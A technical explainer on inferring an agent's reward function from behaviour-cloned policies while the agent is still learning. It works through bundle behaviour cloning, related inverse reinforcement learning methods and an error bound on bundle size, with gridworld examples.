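# Estimating an agent's reward function from a set of behaviourally cloned policies

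## Why an observer needs clones to infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, which reward function, or numerical score, the agent is optimising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores highly. The agent in IRL might be a driver, a robot or a program, and the observer may want to predict what it will do in new circumstances or build a second agent with the same aim.

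Many IRL methods take the agent's policy as input, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Observers often don't have access to the policy, only a record of what the agent did. With behaviour cloning, an observer can train a model to reproduce the recorded actions and use that model, the clone, in place of the real policy. If the agent is still learning, its policy keeps changing, so the observer needs a series of clones, one for each stretch of its training.

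### A gridworld and its vocabulary

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), by Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, uses a gridworld with seven rows and seven columns. The agent starts in the top-left square and moves right, left or down at each time step. The bottom-right square carries a reward of 20, and every other square carries a penalty of 2 to 5 points, depending on the square.

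The square where the agent stands is its state, and each of the three moves is an action. A trajectory is the ordered list of states and actions from one run, here 15 steps long. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field, as the states and actions together with the rule for how actions change the state, the reward function and a discount factor.

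The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding up the discounted rewards of a trajectory gives its return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The shortest route to the goal takes twelve moves. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value used in the 2024 experiments, the 20 points at the end of that route count as 19.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they would count as 6.3, and the points lost on the first few squares would affect an agent's choices much more.

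A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In the centre square, it might give moving right a probability of 0.6, moving down 0.3 and moving left 0.1. The policy for the whole grid consists of 147 probabilities, three for each of the 49 squares. Because the policy is partly random, the agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories the policy produces. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return.

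### Copying the agent and explaining it

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on state-action pairs. If the record shows the agent in the centre square twenty times and it moved right twelve times, a good clone will assign a probability of about 0.6 to moving right there. The procedure requires neither the reward function nor a model of the environment, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out, and this is much of its appeal.

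The clone predicts the agent's next move on that grid. Suppose someone walls off a square on the agent's usual route. The clone keeps trying to move down into the wall, because the agent nearly always moved down at that point. Someone who knew the reward of each square could plan a detour, and could expect the agent to find one too after some practice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which depends on the dynamics under which the observer trained it, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new dynamics. The paper adds that a reward inferred in one environment transfers only to environments that resemble it in a particular technical sense. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, make the distinction in travel data, where a model can match the routes drivers take but fail to predict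 what they would do after a toll or a road closure.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so even a perfect clone of the agent's policy would leave its reward ambiguous. If every square in the grid has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, including the agent's. Doubling every reward also leaves the best route unchanged. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first IRL algorithms in 2000, treats this degeneracy as a key issue and breaks ties by preferring rewards under which the observed policy clearly beats its rivals. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because rescaling and the adjustments known as reward shaping never alter the optimal policy. The ambiguity is a problem when two rewards agree wherever the observer has data but disagree about squares the agent never entered, as Gleave and Toyer point out.

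### Where the reward shows up in a policy

Two models of how a reward shapes behaviour recur in this literature, and both involve quantities that no trajectory contains.

One of them concerns how an agent learns. Many algorithms store the policy as a neural network, or a table, with adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. The policy-gradient update changes them a little at a time:

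$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in parameter space along which the return rises fastest, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). To compute the step, the algorithm multiplies each action's score function (the gradient of its log-probability) by the reward that followed. The textbook algorithm uses the return of the whole trajectory as the multiplier, but Sivakumar and colleagues use a simpler version that counts only the reward of the next square.

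Suppose the agent moves right, into a square worth −5. The update pushes the parameters away from moving right by an amount proportional to 5. An observer who has the parameters before and after the step, the learning rate and the score function can reverse the calculation to recover the −5. Without the parameters, the observer cannot do this, and Sivakumar and colleagues name this as the main challenge of their problem.

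The other model concerns how an agent chooses. Under a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, better actions are more probable but worse ones still happen:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent prefers the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent picks at random, and when $\beta$ is very large, it almost always picks the best action. The formula also lets an observer calculate the difference between two actions' values from the ratio of their probabilities. With $\beta = 1$ and the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre square, moving right is worth 0.69 more than moving down and 1.79 more than moving left. An observer who does not know $\beta$ can calculate these differences only up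 to a common scale.

While the observed agent is still improving its policy, the values in the softmax formula are its current estimates. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) uses this model and assumes that the estimates approach the true values over time. Applying the formula to a beginner's policy therefore gives the beginner's estimates, which may be badly wrong about the reward.

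### What the observer can get hold of

How hard it is to infer the reward depends on the observer's access to the agent. An observer who knows the policy's parameters at each stage of training can calculate probabilities and score functions, and can subtract one set of parameters from the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) starts with this case and assumes that the learning rates and gradients are also known, so a single least-squares formula gives the reward.

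Checkpoints that the observer can query give somewhat less information. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from one moment in training. The observer can place it in any of the 49 squares, even ones the agent seldom visited, and read the probabilities of the three actions. The parameters may be hidden, for example if the system's owner lets others run it but doesn't share its files. A method based on action probabilities can still use the checkpoint directly, but for one based on parameter changes, the observer could fit their own network to the probabilities.

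Some observers have only recorded behaviour. One trajectory in the gridworld contains fifteen state-action pairs, so it misses most squares and usually shows only one move in each square it visits. An agent that moves right with probability 0.99 would almost always produce a single move to the right, but an agent with probability 0.4 would also produce one quite often. Clones are useful in this case. A clone gives the observer an estimate of the probabilities and, because it is a network with parameters, something to differentiate and subtract.

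*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of how much an observer loses without access to the agent's policies. In one experiment on their own small gridworld, they inferred a reward from two exactly known policies, then trained a fresh agent on it. That agent scored 5.68 under the true reward, the best possible. When the observer saw only trajectories, with 1,000 state-action pairs from each successive policy, the corresponding score averaged 4.68 for the learner that best matched the method's assumptions. The two scores are not cleanly comparable, because in the second test the observer also assumed the wrong value for the randomness of the agent's choices (0.7 instead of the true 0.3). The learner itself had reached only 4.18 by then, so agents trained on the inferred reward still outperformed it on average.

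### Why a learner needs more than one clone

Standard IRL assumes that the agent is already an expert, or close to it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues object that people and machines are often still learning while the observer collects the data. One of their examples is a film recommender observing a user who doesn't yet know which genres they enjoy. In the gridworld, a beginner steps into −5 squares by mistake, and an observer who treats those mistakes as good play will infer that the squares are attractive.

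Some IRL methods allow for mistakes. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, treats bad moves as random slips by an agent that otherwise pursues its reward. This helps when an agent makes occasional mistakes at a steady rate, but it helps less when the agent is still learning, because a learner's errors are frequent at first, concentrate in squares it has not yet figured out, and then fade.

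Cloning has the same problem. The 2024 gridworld experiment recorded 5,000 trajectories (75,000 state-action pairs) while the agent learned. Suppose the observer trains one clone on all of this data. If the agent moved right from the centre square a third of the time in the first half of training and 90 per cent of the time in the second, with equally many visits in each, the clone will move right there about 62 per cent of the time. The mix of early and late behaviour differs in other squares. If the trained agent never enters the bottom-left corner, all the data from that corner come from early in training, so the clone imitates a beginner there and something close to an expert near the goal. The agent may never have had such a policy during training.

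Pooling all the trajectories into a single clone also discards the most useful part of the record, the difference between one policy and the next, from which an observer can infer the reward under the policy-gradient model. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group consecutive trajectories into bundles and train one clone on each.

It is sometimes sensible for an observer to wait until the agent has finished learning and clone it once. But collecting enough expert data takes time, and as Sivakumar and colleagues remark, an observer cannot always tell whether the policy has stopped changing. An agent that must cooperate or compete with others may also need to know their aims before any of them becomes an expert. The mistakes agents make while learning are informative too. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations and then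 learns to avoid them. Experts keep to a narrow range of good states, so their data contain little information about other states.

### From *Learning from a Learner* to bundles

Jacq and colleagues introduced the problem at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019, using the example of a board game. Alice learns the game by playing against her grandfather, while Bob, who shares no language with either of them, watches her improve and tries to work out the rules. Jacq and colleagues call Alice the learner and Bob the observer. They model each of the learner's new policies as a softmax over the values of the previous one. When only trajectories are available, the observer first estimates the policies by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning.

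Ramponi and colleagues replied a year later that many algorithms, and most people, do not improve so steadily. They modelled the learner as following the policy gradient, which allows for steps that make performance worse. Their algorithm, LOGEL, clones a policy from each batch of trajectories and looks for the reward that best accounts for the parameter changes from one clone to the next. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features that the observer chooses beforehand.

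In both of these set-ups, the observer receives data in batches and knows that each batch comes from a single policy. An agent that updates after every run leaves only one short trajectory per policy, which is far too little data to clone it. Bundling is meant to address this problem. *Adaptive Planning in Changing Policies and Environments*, Sivakumar's 2023 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, includes the method among other topics. The 2024 paper by Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues presents it on its own and uses a neural network instead of LOGEL's hand-picked features.

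The 2024 paper somewhat overstates how much it differs from LOGEL. It says the earlier experiments assumed known policy parameters and so needed no cloning, but this is true only of the first gridworld test. In the second, Ramponi and colleagues estimated the parameters of four different learners from their trajectories. The 2024 paper adds the bundling and a more flexible reward model, but the observer must still know the learning rate and the form of the agent's update.

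## Building a clone for each stretch of behaviour

Sivakumar and colleagues set out bundle behaviour cloning as a loop of six lines, and most of it amounts to counting.

### Cutting, counting and fitting

The observer keeps the trajectories in the order the agent produced them and picks a bundle size $B$. The first $B$ trajectories form the first bundle, the next $B$ form the second, and so on. Each bundle produces one clone, so a record of $E$ trajectories yields $M = E/B$ clones. The observer can instead slide a window of $B$ trajectories along the record one trajectory at a time, which yields $M = E - B + 1$ clones.

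In the gridworld experiment, $E$ was 5,000 and $B$ was 15. That gave 333 clones, each based on 15 trajectories of 15 steps, or 225 state-action pairs. (Sivakumar and colleagues' rule is to round up, which would give 334, so they seem to have dropped the five leftover trajectories.) A sliding window would have given 4,986 clones from the same record, but neighbouring bundles would share 14 of their 15 trajectories. Any real difference between neighbouring clones would therefore come from the one trajectory dropped and the one added.

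For each bundle $k$, the observer counts how often the agent took each action in each square and divides by the number of visits to that square to get a frequency, $\rho_k(a|s)$. If the agent passed through the centre square five times, moving right three times and down twice, the frequencies are 0.6 for right, 0.4 for down and 0 for left. The agent's true probabilities might well be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because a move with probability 0.1 has a 59 per cent chance of not occurring in five visits.

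A typical square gets about five visits, since 225 pairs spread evenly over 49 squares would come to 4.6 per square. The actual spread is uneven. Every trajectory starts in the top-left square, so that square gets at least 15 of the pairs.

The observer then trains a small neural network, with weights $\psi_k$, to output these frequencies. The loss is the mean squared error over the three actions, added up over all the squares:

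$$\text{loss}(\psi_k) = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{3} \sum_{a} \left( \pi_{\psi_k}(a|s) - \rho_k(a|s) \right)^2$$

In the main experiment, the network had two layers and 16 hidden units, the same shape as the agent's network. The published loop has one weight update per bundle and no stopping rule. At Sivakumar and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00075, one update would leave each clone almost identical to the previous one, so in practice the observer presumably repeats the update many times.

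Like a single clone of the whole record, a bundle still mixes several policies, so $B$ has to be smaller when the agent changes faster.

### Squares the agent never entered

The loss includes every square in the grid, even those the agent did not enter during the bundle. For those squares the frequency is zero divided by zero, and Sivakumar and colleagues do not specify the clone's target. This could affect most of the grid late in training, because an agent that has settled on one route of twelve moves passes through only 13 of the 49 squares.

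One option is to set the target to one third for each move. An observer could easily get the same effect by accident if the table of frequencies starts out full of zeros and the code never overwrites the empty rows. The squared differences in an empty row then add up to $\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2$, compared with $\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$ for a target of one third each. The two differ only by a constant, so training pushes the clone towards random movement either way.

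This amounts to inventing data. Suppose the agent learned early on to move right along the bottom row, then found a better route and stopped going there. Over the following bundles, the clones would drift back to random moves in that row, and an observer comparing them would wrongly conclude that the agent had unlearned how to act there.

It seems better to leave empty squares out of the loss. The clone's probabilities for those squares then come from its initial weights and from what the network generalises from other squares. How much it generalises depends on how the network represents the state. If the input is a row number and a column number, all the squares share the same weights, so training on one square shifts the predictions for its neighbours. If each square has its own input, the weights attached to an unvisited square don't change, but training can still shift its predictions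 through the output layer, which all squares share. In both cases the clone gives definite probabilities for squares for which the bundle contains no direct evidence. Unsurprisingly, the inferred rewards were later least certain in the bottom-left corner, where the agent seldom went.

### Likelihood and entropy

Ramponi and colleagues fit their clones by maximum likelihood, which is the more common choice. For each batch of data $D_i$, the observer looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable:

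$$\max_{\theta_i} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) = \max_{\theta_i} \sum_s n_i(s) \sum_a \rho_i(a|s) \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s)$$

The right-hand side groups the pairs by state, with $n_i(s)$ as the number of visits to state $s$. If the policy is a table with separate entries for each square, likelihood and squared error both give the observed frequencies in every visited square. Their solutions differ when a small network can't fit every square at once. Likelihood gives a square with 15 visits fifteen times the weight of a square with one, while the squared-error loss weights them equally, so a single stray move in a remote square can affect the clone as much as the much better measured frequencies at the start. With fewer than five pairs per square on average, weighting by visits looks like the safer default. It also handles empty squares by giving them a weight of zero.

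Likelihood also penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. If the agent entered a square once and the clone gave its move a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The penalty rises to 6.9 at a probability of 0.001 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas the squared error for one square cannot exceed two thirds.

Ramponi and colleagues' batches are already sorted by policy, so their observer doesn't have to decide where one policy ends and the next begins. If the learner follows the policy gradient, its first policy, learning rates and reward together determine every later policy, so an observer could fit the whole record at once and require the clones to be consistent with each other. Ramponi and colleagues considered this but rejected it as impractical, because the observer would have to differentiate the expected return as many times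 as there are learning steps. They fit each clone separately instead, which ignores the fact that the policies come from a single learning process.

Jacq and colleagues add a term to the likelihood for entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$\max_{\theta_k} \sum_{(s,a) \in D_k} \left[ \ln \pi_{\theta_k}(a|s) + \lambda H(\pi_{\theta_k}(\cdot|s)) \right]$$

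The published formula has a minus sign before the entropy term, which would favour near-certain clones. The term's stated purpose is to prevent such clones, so the sign is probably a misprint. The term is useful because the method takes the logarithm of the clone's probabilities. A table fitted by likelihood alone gives probability zero to any action that doesn't appear in the data for a visited state, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

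If the agent visited a square once and then moved right, maximising likelihood alone gives that move a probability of 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, the best fit is about 84 per cent for right and 8 per cent for each of the other moves. More data don't reduce the entropy term's influence, because the term is added once for every recorded pair. A hundred visits, all followed by a move right, would still give 84 per cent. Such a clone therefore understates how decisive a well-trained agent is, unless the observer keeps $\lambda$ small.

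Jacq and colleagues also picked a learner that is easy to clone. For their simulated robots they used proximal policy optimization, which holds the policy fixed while it collects each batch of experience. The observer got 2,048 state-action pairs per policy, nine times as many as in a gridworld bundle. They note that the problem is harder when the learner updates after every action.

### Why each clone starts from the one before

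In bundle behaviour cloning, every clone after the first starts training from its predecessor's weights. This saves computing time and helps keep the weights of successive clones comparable. Sivakumar and colleagues infer the reward from $\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k$, the change in weights from one clone to the next, which would mean little if the weights were not comparable.

Very different weights can give exactly the same policy. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the output, and 16 units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, so doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it also leaves the output the same. Two clones that started from different random weights could therefore both reproduce the agent perfectly and still have very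 different weights. The difference between their weights could be large even if the agent hadn't changed.

A clone that starts from its predecessor's weights will usually end up near them, with the hidden units in the same order. If the agent's behaviour has stayed the same, training has little to correct beyond sampling noise. But old errors can carry over. If training on a bundle stops too early, the clone still partly imitates the agent's behaviour from earlier bundles.

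As a further precaution, Sivakumar and colleagues compare only the last layer, whose 48 weights connect the 16 hidden units to the three actions. This excludes variation in the earlier layer, but the clones still need the shared starting point because reordering the hidden units also reorders those 48 weights.

Even with both precautions, the clone's hidden units may have a different scale from the agent's. Suppose one unit in the clone has twice the output of the matching unit in the agent and outgoing weights half as large, so the two networks have the same policy. When a reward changes the agent's outgoing weight, the clone's weight has to change by only half as much to match the new policy. But the clone's score function for that weight is twice the agent's, because the unit's output is doubled. An observer who divides the weight change by the score function therefore gets a quarter of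 the true reward $R$, or $R/c^2$ for a scale factor $c$. If $c$ were the same for every unit, the whole reward function would be scaled evenly, which would be harmless. But nothing in the procedure keeps $c$ the same across units, because the first clone starts from its own random weights.

LOGEL compares parameters too, and the guarantee that Ramponi and colleagues cite for maximum likelihood assumes that no two parameter settings give the same policy. This assumption can hold for the policy in their own error analysis, which is linear in its features, but it fails for a network with hidden units. An observer who works from action probabilities, as Jacq and colleagues do, avoids this problem and can train every clone from scratch.

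### One clone for the whole history

An observer could also train one clone on the whole record, with the current state and the history up to that point as inputs. Its weights stay fixed, but its predictions change as the history grows, so it can imitate both the beginner and the expert.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues built clones of this kind in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They trained reinforcement learning agents on many related tasks and saved each agent's full learning history. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each action from the history before it. Because the agents improve during each history, the transformer can predict well only by capturing how they improve.

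In one set of tasks, the agent searched for an invisible goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The transformer improved at new tasks by trial and error without any change to its weights. A comparison model trained only on expert trajectories failed to do this in most settings. Laskin and colleagues also needed a history of two to four episodes for near-optimal learning. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) likewise treats training segments that span several episodes as crucial.

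Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfectly trained model of this kind would do. With $x_t$ as the history and $M$ as the task, its action probabilities are

$$\pi(a_t|x_t) = \sum_M P(M|x_t) \, P(a_t|x_t, M)$$

The model infers the task from the history and then acts as the original learner would at that stage of the task. The grid tasks differ in where the reward is, so $P(M|x_t)$ is close to what an observer doing IRL is trying to estimate.

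The method needs data this observer doesn't have. The histories in Algorithm Distillation include the reward at every step, and an observer with access to those would have nothing left to infer. The method also needs many learners. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the grid tasks and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze, whereas the gridworld observer has one. Even a successful model holds its estimate of the task implicitly in its activations, so there are no successive sets of weights to subtract. It could supply action probabilities for any moment in training, which would suit methods that work from probabilities, but so far researchers have mostly used the approach to build agents that adapt quickly.

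Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation needed for long histories, which grows with the square of their length in a standard transformer. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) uses Mamba, a sequence model that needs less computation for long inputs. Ma and colleagues compress older history into a fixed number of memory slots. In one of their tests, the model pulled slot machines 50 times, processed a series of meaningless steps, and then pulled 50 more times. By then, a standard model with a short memory no longer had access to the earlier pulls and started exploring again. The model with compressed memory performed about as well as the original algorithm after interruptions of 200 steps, although it had trained only on interruptions of 50.

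*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when the task changes partway through. Old experience can then mislead the model about the current task, though it may become useful again if the earlier task returns. An agent's old behaviour could mislead an observer in the same way if the agent's goals had changed.

### Agents with several goals

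Experts with different goals need separate clones, even if none of them is learning. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, consider a group of experts who may have different goals. They clone each expert separately by maximum likelihood, then group the experts by reward function. To do this, the observer uses the current reward estimates to calculate the probability that each expert is pursuing each reward. The observer then re-estimates every reward from all the experts' data, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. The observer has to know which expert produced each trajectory and how many different rewards there are.

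Behaviour is sorted by reward because different policies can be optimal for the same reward. Two agents might reach the goal by different but equally good routes. Their clones would then choose different actions in many squares of the grid, but pooling the agents' data would still give a better estimate of the reward they share.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group similar trajectories before learning one reward per group. A transformer converts each trajectory into a point in an abstract space, with similar trajectories close together, and a clustering algorithm finds the groups. The observer doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance and can check the grouping before learning any rewards. In their experiments, the method beat Ess-InfoGAIL, an existing method that needs this number,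 on both clustering and reward learning. The drawback is that two experts with the same goal but different habits end up in separate groups, with less data for each.

If all the trajectories come from a single learner, grouping them by behaviour would probably separate the clumsy early ones from the skilled late ones and wrongly treat each group as the work of an expert with its own goal. Grouping might still help an observer decide where to end one bundle and begin the next, which would be less arbitrary than starting a new bundle after every fifteenth trajectory.

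Goals can also change within a trajectory. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, assign every single step to one of $K$ goals. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory so far, gives each goal $k$ a weight $f_k$ at step $i$. The method multiplies that weight by the probability of the recorded action under the policy for that goal:

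$$w_{i,k} = \frac{f_k \, \pi_k(a_i|s_i)}{\sum_j f_j \, \pi_j(a_i|s_i)}$$

If two goals start with equal weight and the recorded move has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second, the step counts 86 per cent towards the first goal. The method then uses these weights to re-estimate each goal's reward from the steps, and repeats. Each policy here is derived from its estimated reward, so it is not an independent clone.

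Sheng and colleagues tested this on recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints. With $K = 3$, the method found one goal of reaching the water, one of returning to the entrance and one that looked like exploration. It predicted unseen stretches of movement better than SWIRL, an earlier method whose memory is limited to a fixed number of past steps, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73.

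The model assumes that every step is close to optimal for one of the goals. A mouse that hasn't yet found the water has to wander, and the model has to attribute that wandering to some goal. Some of what it labels exploration could therefore be an early stage of learning to reach the water.

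## How many clones, and how much data for each

The bundle size $B$ determines how many clones the observer gets and how much data goes into each. With the 5,000 gridworld trajectories, the observer can train 333 clones on 225 state-action pairs each, or 50 clones on 1,500 pairs each. The larger bundles give a typical square about 30 visits instead of five, which reduces the typical sampling error in a frequency of 0.6 from 0.22 to 0.09, but each clone then blends about 100 successive policies.

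Sivakumar and colleagues chose 15 trajectories per bundle after comparing how fast the clones' weights changed at several bundle sizes. They also proved a bound on a clone's error, which shows how the best bundle size depends on how fast the agent changes. The bound builds on an older result about agents that don't change.

### Cloning a fixed policy

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$ and the observer trains a clone $\hat\pi$ on $T$ state-action pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

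$$D(\hat\pi, \pi) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}$$

$D(\hat\pi, \pi)$ measures how far the clone is from the agent's policy. In each state, the distance between them is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the agent's probabilities in the centre square are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the clone's are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the distance is 0.1. $D$ is the average of the squared distances over all states, weighted by the visitation distribution $d^\pi$, which gives more weight to states the agent visits more often and discounts later visits. On the right, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies from which the observer picks the clone. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 1.4 to the numerator, while doubling the data halves the bound.

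*FLAMBE* (2020), by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, proves this guarantee as a general theorem about maximum likelihood. The proof uses the fact that, as the record grows, a candidate far from the true policy becomes exponentially less likely to fit it as well as the true policy does. The logarithm of $|\Pi|$ appears because the bound has to cover every candidate at once.

The theorem requires the clone to be fitted by maximum likelihood over a finite set of candidates that includes the true policy. Sivakumar and colleagues fit their clones by squared error, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't cover them. The original theorem also averages over the distributions that produced the recorded states, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues average over $d^\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, about 98.5 per cent of the weight of $d^\pi$ falls on steps after the fifteenth, when the gridworld trajectories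 have already ended.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a related guarantee without discounting. It compares the probabilities that the clone and the agent give to entire trajectories, and its bound is $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. Closeness over entire trajectories is stronger than closeness in an average state, but the observer needs more data for it, because a bundle of 15 trajectories counts as 15 observations instead of 225.

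### The cost of mixing policies

Now suppose the bundle contains one trajectory from each of $B$ successive policies, $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^B$. Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between consecutive policies is at most $\epsilon$, the drift, in every state. They bound the distance between the bundle's clone, $\hat\pi^{1:B}$, and the first policy, $\pi^1$, using the average policy $\pi^{1:B} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \pi^i$.

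The distance from the clone to $\pi^1$ is at most the distance from the clone to the average plus the distance from the average to $\pi^1$. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so

$$D(\hat\pi^{1:B}, \pi^1) \le 2\,D(\hat\pi^{1:B}, \pi^{1:B}) + 2\,D(\pi^{1:B}, \pi^1)$$

with all three averages taken over the states that $\pi^1$ visits.

The last policy in the bundle is $B-1$ updates away from the first, $\pi^1$, so the two differ by at most $(B-1)\epsilon$. The average policy can't be further from $\pi^1$ than that. This gap contributes $2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2$.

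The observer has $BT$ pairs with which to bound the gap between the clone and the average policy. The single-policy guarantee gives $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/(BT)$, which doubles to $4\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/(BT)$. But this covers the states that the average policy visits, which may differ from those that $\pi^1$ visits. A small change in action probabilities can send the agent to different squares, and the effect builds up over a run. By a standard lemma, the differences in visitation, summed over all states, are at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average difference between the policies. Sivakumar and colleagues then assume the worst case, in which the clone is completely wrong wherever visitation has changed. This adds $4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

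The three contributions together make up their Theorem 1, which holds with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2$:

$$D(\hat\pi^{1:B}, \pi^1) \le \underbrace{\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\epsilon}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{visitation}} + \underbrace{\frac{4\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT}}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{2\epsilon^2(B-1)^2}_{\text{mixing}}$$

Larger bundles reduce the sampling term and increase the other two. The mixing term is tiny when the drift is small, because it contains $\epsilon^2$. Leaving it out and setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives the best bundle size:

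$$B^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\gamma\,\epsilon\,T}}$$

If the agent changes four times as fast, the bundles should be half as large. Bundles should also be smaller when trajectories are longer, since each trajectory already contains more data.

### Two worked cases

Both cases below use $\delta = 0.05$ and the same set of candidates, the $3^{49}$ deterministic policies that pick one of three moves in each of the 49 squares, so $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 56.8. Sivakumar and colleagues give no figure for their agent's drift. The gridworld column therefore uses a value at which their choice of $B = 15$ is best, which is true of any drift between about 0.000016 and 0.000018.

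| | Longer runs | The gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Pairs per trajectory $T$ | 1,000 | 15 |
| Drift $\epsilon$ | 0.0001 | 0.000017 |
| Best bundle size $B$ | 8 | 15 |
| Visitation term | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Sampling term | 0.028 | 1.01 |
| Mixing term | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Bound for the bundle | 0.054 | 1.96 |
| Bound for one trajectory | 0.114 | 7.58 |

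With longer runs, bundling cuts the bound by half. Taking square roots, the clone's typical distance from the agent's policy is at most 0.23, compared with 0.34 for a clone of one trajectory. These are large errors for something meant to stand in for the policy, but the bound does limit them. (The theorem's confidence level is slightly lower than that of the single-policy guarantee. Adjusting for this lowers the last row to 0.112 and 7.49, which changes nothing important.)

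In the gridworld, the bound falls by almost three quarters, to 1.96, but is still useless because a squared total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The sampling term alone is 1.01, so the theorem would be uninformative for bundles of 15 even if the agent had never changed.

Considering only deterministic policies also makes the sampling term too small, because the agent moves partly at random and its true policy isn't in that set. If the candidates instead include every policy whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possibilities per square and the logarithm rises to 208. The sampling term for a bundle of 15 is then 3.7.

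The drift in the gridworld column is too low as well. Suppose the agent starts by choosing each move with probability one third and ends up almost certain of its move in some square. Its policy there has changed by about 0.67 in total variation distance. Spread evenly over 5,000 trajectories, that is 0.00013 per update, eight times the drift at which 15 is the best bundle size. The drift is defined as the largest single change, so it is at least this average. At a drift of 0.00013, the theorem's bound is best for bundles of five. For bundles of 15 it is about 8.5, which is worse than for a single trajectory.

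This probably reflects a weakness in the theorem more than a bad choice of bundle size. The factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the visitation term is 3,996 when $\gamma$ is 0.999, because the lemma lets small differences build up over roughly a thousand steps, but the trajectories last only 15. Two agents whose policies differ by at most $x$ in every state will have diverged with probability at most $tx$ after $t$ steps. Averaging this over the 15 steps replaces the 3,996 with 28. With a drift of 0.00013, the best bundle size is then about 64 trajectories and the bound is 0.47. The bound is still weak, but it is below 1, and the best size of 64 suggests that bundles of 15 trajectories were too small if the agent changed at a steady rate.

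The theorem covers one clone at a time. An observer who wants it to hold for all 333 clones at once can divide $\delta$ by 333, which adds only 5.8 to the logarithm. The main drawback of using more clones is that each gets less data.

### Dependent policies and unequal visits

Sivakumar and colleagues apply the single-policy guarantee to a bundle by assuming that the policies behind its trajectories are independent. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in practice, since the agent computes each policy from the one before.

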